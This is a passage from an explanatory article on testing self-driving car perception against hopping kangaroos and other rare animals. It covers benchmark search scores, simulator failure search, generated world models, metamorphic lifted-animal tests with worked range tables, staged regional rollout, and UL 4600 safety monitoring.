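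*WOD-E2E* comes from a search, and Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAD*, tested how well such searches work. They combined 423,798 images from 11 driving datasets, and annotators spent eight months looking at every image and marking 90 kinds of rare object and scene. A search model then had to rank the images by how well they matched a description, such as "cow". It was scored by average precision, which here measures how close to the top of the ranking the right images appear.

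Eight labels cover real animals, and five cover statues of animals. Kangaroos have no label of their own. The table gives scores in percent for NARADIO, the best model overall, and for whichever of the eight text-based models did best on each animal.

| Animal | NARADIO | Best model for that animal |
|---|---|---|
| Deer | 40.9 | 48.0 |
| Sheep | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| Cow | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| Dog | 28.2 | 29.7 |
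| Horse | 4.8 | 14.9 |
| Other wildlife | 4.2 | 16.7 |
| Cat | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Donkey | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Some kinds of object appear in so few images that one find can change the score a lot, but scores are generally low. Searches for cows returned animal warning signs more often than searches for the signs did. Another model, BLIP2, scored 13.5% on the largest third of objects and 1.5% on the smallest third. A carmaker searching its archive for kangaroos would therefore tend to find the close ones and miss those at the distances where a car has to start braking.

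Searching for a hop would be harder still. An engineer could type "an animal with its feet off the ground", but the models often matched the object and not its state. For the query "vehicles with an open boot", most of them ranked vehicles with large closed boots highest. The benchmark also uses single images, so it does not test whether a model can find examples of a particular motion.

### Simulators and the search for failures

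In a conventional simulator, engineers choose the scene and know the true distance to everything in it. The Deakin team generated its kangaroo images in such a simulator and found that scores on synthetic images poorly predicted scores on real ones.

A simulator can run far more cases than a test track, but not all of them. A scene with six adjustable settings and ten values for each has a million combinations. Search software tries a few, measures how close each came to a collision, and concentrates on settings near the worst results. Suppose one setting is the height of an animal's feet, and the car uses the ground-contact rule with a camera 1.3 m above the road. Raising the feet by 5 cm makes the estimated range 4% too long, and 10 cm makes it 8% too long. The braking margin shrinks each time, so the software keeps raising the animal and would find Volvo's fault even if nobody had specified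 a kangaroo.

The search could find this fault only if the simulator allowed the animal to leave the ground. If the programmers fixed all animals to the road surface, the search would never find it, because the simulator would be built on the same assumption as the car's software. Some simulators also skip the camera and give the planning software the true position of each object. These can test how a car reacts to a kangaroo but not whether it estimates the distance correctly.

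### Generated animals

A generative world model is a neural network that produces successive frames of a scene and responds to the car's actions. Waymo (2026) introduced one based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which was trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo adapted the model to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can request a scene in words, without building the animal or programming its gait. Waymo's examples included an elephant, a Texas longhorn, a lion and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex.

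Waymo presented these scenes as demonstrations and did not describe comparing the generated animals' movements with those of real animals. The elephant scene would not expose a ground-contact error in any case, because elephants keep at least one foot on the ground even when they run.

Engineers could check a generated kangaroo against physics. While an animal is in free flight, gravity fixes the relation between the time in the air, T, and the height that its centre of mass rises:

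rise = gT²/8

where g is 9.8 m/s². This gives the 9 cm calculated earlier for a flight of 0.27 seconds, whereas a rise of half a metre requires 0.64 seconds. If the generated animal's body rose half a metre in 0.27 seconds, it would be moving as if gravity were more than five times too strong. The centre of mass is not a visible point, and it shifts within the body as the legs fold, so this check would catch only large errors. Engineers could also measure whether the feet slide while they touch the road, and compare the rhythm with recordings of real kangaroos.

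The lidar data need a separate check. Waymo can also turn ordinary dashcam videos into simulations with several sensors, and these videos could include Australian footage of kangaroos. A dashcam does not record distance, so the world model has to infer it. If the model has learned that things higher in the picture are farther away, it may place the lidar points of a hopping kangaroo at 57 m instead of 35 m. Distance estimates from a camera system with the same fault would match the simulated lidar, so the test would miss the error it was meant to find. Comparing generated lidar with real lidar recorded beside the same camera would reveal the error if some of the recordings contained animals off the ground.

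### Changing one thing at a time

Engineers can also alter a recording and state in advance how the system's output should change, if at all. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and they call the stated relation a property. For example, the estimated distance to a cow should stay the same if an engineer mirrors the picture from left to right or changes the cow's coat from brown to black. These tests need no human labels, since the engineer compares two outputs of the same system.

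A property test for the mid-hop error would lift an animal off the road and require the estimated range to stay the same. It could work as follows:

1. Choose pictures of animals standing on flat road under an overcast sky, with the true range measured by lidar.
2. Cut out the animal, fill the gap with road, and paste the animal back in its original place. If this alone changes the estimated range, the system is reacting to the editing, and the engineer has to improve the pictures before going on.
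3. Raise the cut-out without changing its size, and leave the soft shadow on the road. To imitate a lift of d metres at range Z, move it up by fd/Z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels.
4. Record the new range estimate and compare it with the estimate from step 2 and with the ground-contact prediction, which is the original range multiplied by Y/(Y − d) for a camera at height Y.
5. Repeat at several heights, ranges and places, and with different animals.

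The wallaby's shadow stays in the scene because, without it, a wallaby lifted off the road may look exactly like a larger animal farther away. In sunshine, the shadow should also move along the road as the wallaby rises.

For an animal 35 m away, with the example camera 1.3 m above the road, the numbers are:

| Lift | Move up by | Correct range | Ground-contact prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 2.9 pixels | 35 m | 37.9 m |
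| 0.2 m | 5.7 pixels | 35 m | 41.4 m |
| 0.3 m | 8.6 pixels | 35 m | 45.5 m |
| 0.5 m | 14.3 pixels | 35 m | 56.9 m |

To pass, a system should reasonably be expected to detect the animal at every height and change its range estimate by no more than 10%. For an animal at 35 m, the highest acceptable estimate is 38.5 m. A system that relied entirely on the contact point would pass at 0.1 m and fail at the other three heights, so the larger lifts are essential. By the rule of three, no failures in 300 independent scenes would give 95% confidence that the system fails in fewer than 1% of such scenes.

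The comparison in step 4 also measures partial reliance on ground contact. If a lift of half a metre raises the distance estimate from 35 to 42 m, the estimate has moved 7 m, or 32% of the 21.9 m increase that ground contact predicts. The system still fails, but its error is smaller than the geometry alone would suggest.

A system that always answered "35 m" would pass the lifted-animal test, so the engineer should also move the animal up and shrink it together, as if it were farther away, and require the estimate to grow. MonoDepth, the network that van Dijk and de Croon tested, would probably fail the lifted-animal test, because its estimates changed with an object's position even when the object's size stayed the same.

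Still pictures cannot test the tracker or any method that uses several frames. To test these, the engineer would have to raise and lower the animal over about 0.27 seconds of video and enlarge its image as the car approached. If the car had lidar, the engineer would also have to change the lidar points to match.

### Entering a new region in stages

Even after good tests, the first drives in a new country may bring surprises. A developer can limit the harm by introducing the system in stages. At first the software runs in "shadow mode", where it processes the sensor data and records when it would have braked while a human drives. Next it may issue warnings, or brake only by day or at low speed. The developer removes each restriction when evidence from the previous stage supports doing so. Tesla's limit on night-time service in Austin is one such restriction.

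For kangaroos, shadow mode would be especially useful in cars with both a camera and lidar. If 50 such cars each passed two kangaroos a week, they would record 300 encounters in three weeks, though a group of kangaroos on one verge should count as a single encounter. Each hop provides several frames with the animal in the air, so one good recording could reveal a large range error.

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, first published in 2020 by the safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories. It would not have applied to Volvo's braking feature, which assisted a human driver. The standard requires a safety case from the developer, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. It includes long lists of hazards for the developer to consider and requires an independent assessment of the argument,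 but it does not prescribe a number of test miles or a fixed list of tests.

The standard also requires monitoring after release, using safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, linked to a claim in the safety case. A developer might claim that the camera estimates the distance to anything in the car's path to within 10%. The indicator could be the share of tracked objects for which the camera and lidar distances differ by more than 10%, with a threshold of one in 10,000. In Australia, the share could exceed this threshold long before any car hits a kangaroo. The claim would then be false there, and the developer would have to find out why and correct either the car or the argument.

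A car with only a camera has no second measurement to compare with the first, so its maker would need a weaker indicator, such as the number of animals that appear to move impossibly fast. Monitoring also depends on getting data back from the cars. A robotaxi company owns its fleet and can collect recordings every night, whereas a carmaker needs its customers' permission and a way to transmit the data.

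### Whether testing assumptions reaches the unknown

Testers can test instances by trying the system on particular cases, such as a kangaroo, a wombat and a fallen ladder. They can also test assumptions by identifying what the system depends on being true and deliberately violating it.

The argument for testing assumptions is that one test covers many instances. A system that passes the lifted-object test should also cope with a deer jumping a fence, a bouncing ball, or a plank sticking out from the back of a lorry, even if its developers never thought of these cases. Testing individual instances would require somebody to think of each one, or a car to encounter it.

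However, somebody has to think of an assumption before testing it. Mobileye's list of errors left out objects above the road, and nobody writes down the assumptions of a learned system. A specific case can reveal an assumption that nobody thought of. Researchers discovered MonoDepth's need for a dark bottom edge only when objects they had pasted into images disappeared from its output, and Volvo seems to have discovered its fault by watching real kangaroos.

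The two sides disagree partly about whether an "unknown unknown" is a condition on the road or a weakness in the system. Testing assumptions does reach some unknown conditions, but a test written for a known weakness cannot reach one nobody knows about, so developers depend on varied examples to expose unknown weaknesses. A system may also pass when each edit to a picture is made alone and still fail when an animal raised off the ground is also dark, distant and half hidden by grass. Edited pictures don't show how often such cases occur, and measuring that requires driving in the region.

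Developers can use each surprise to write a more general test. After a Waymo ran over the cat KitKat, for instance, engineers could have tested the broader assumption that something the sensors can no longer detect has gone away, rather than adding a special case for a cat under a parked car. They could take recordings in which an animal walks up to a stopped car, delete the animal from the sensor data at the car's edge, and wait for 5, 30 or 120 seconds. The car should stay stopped until something shows that the animal has left.
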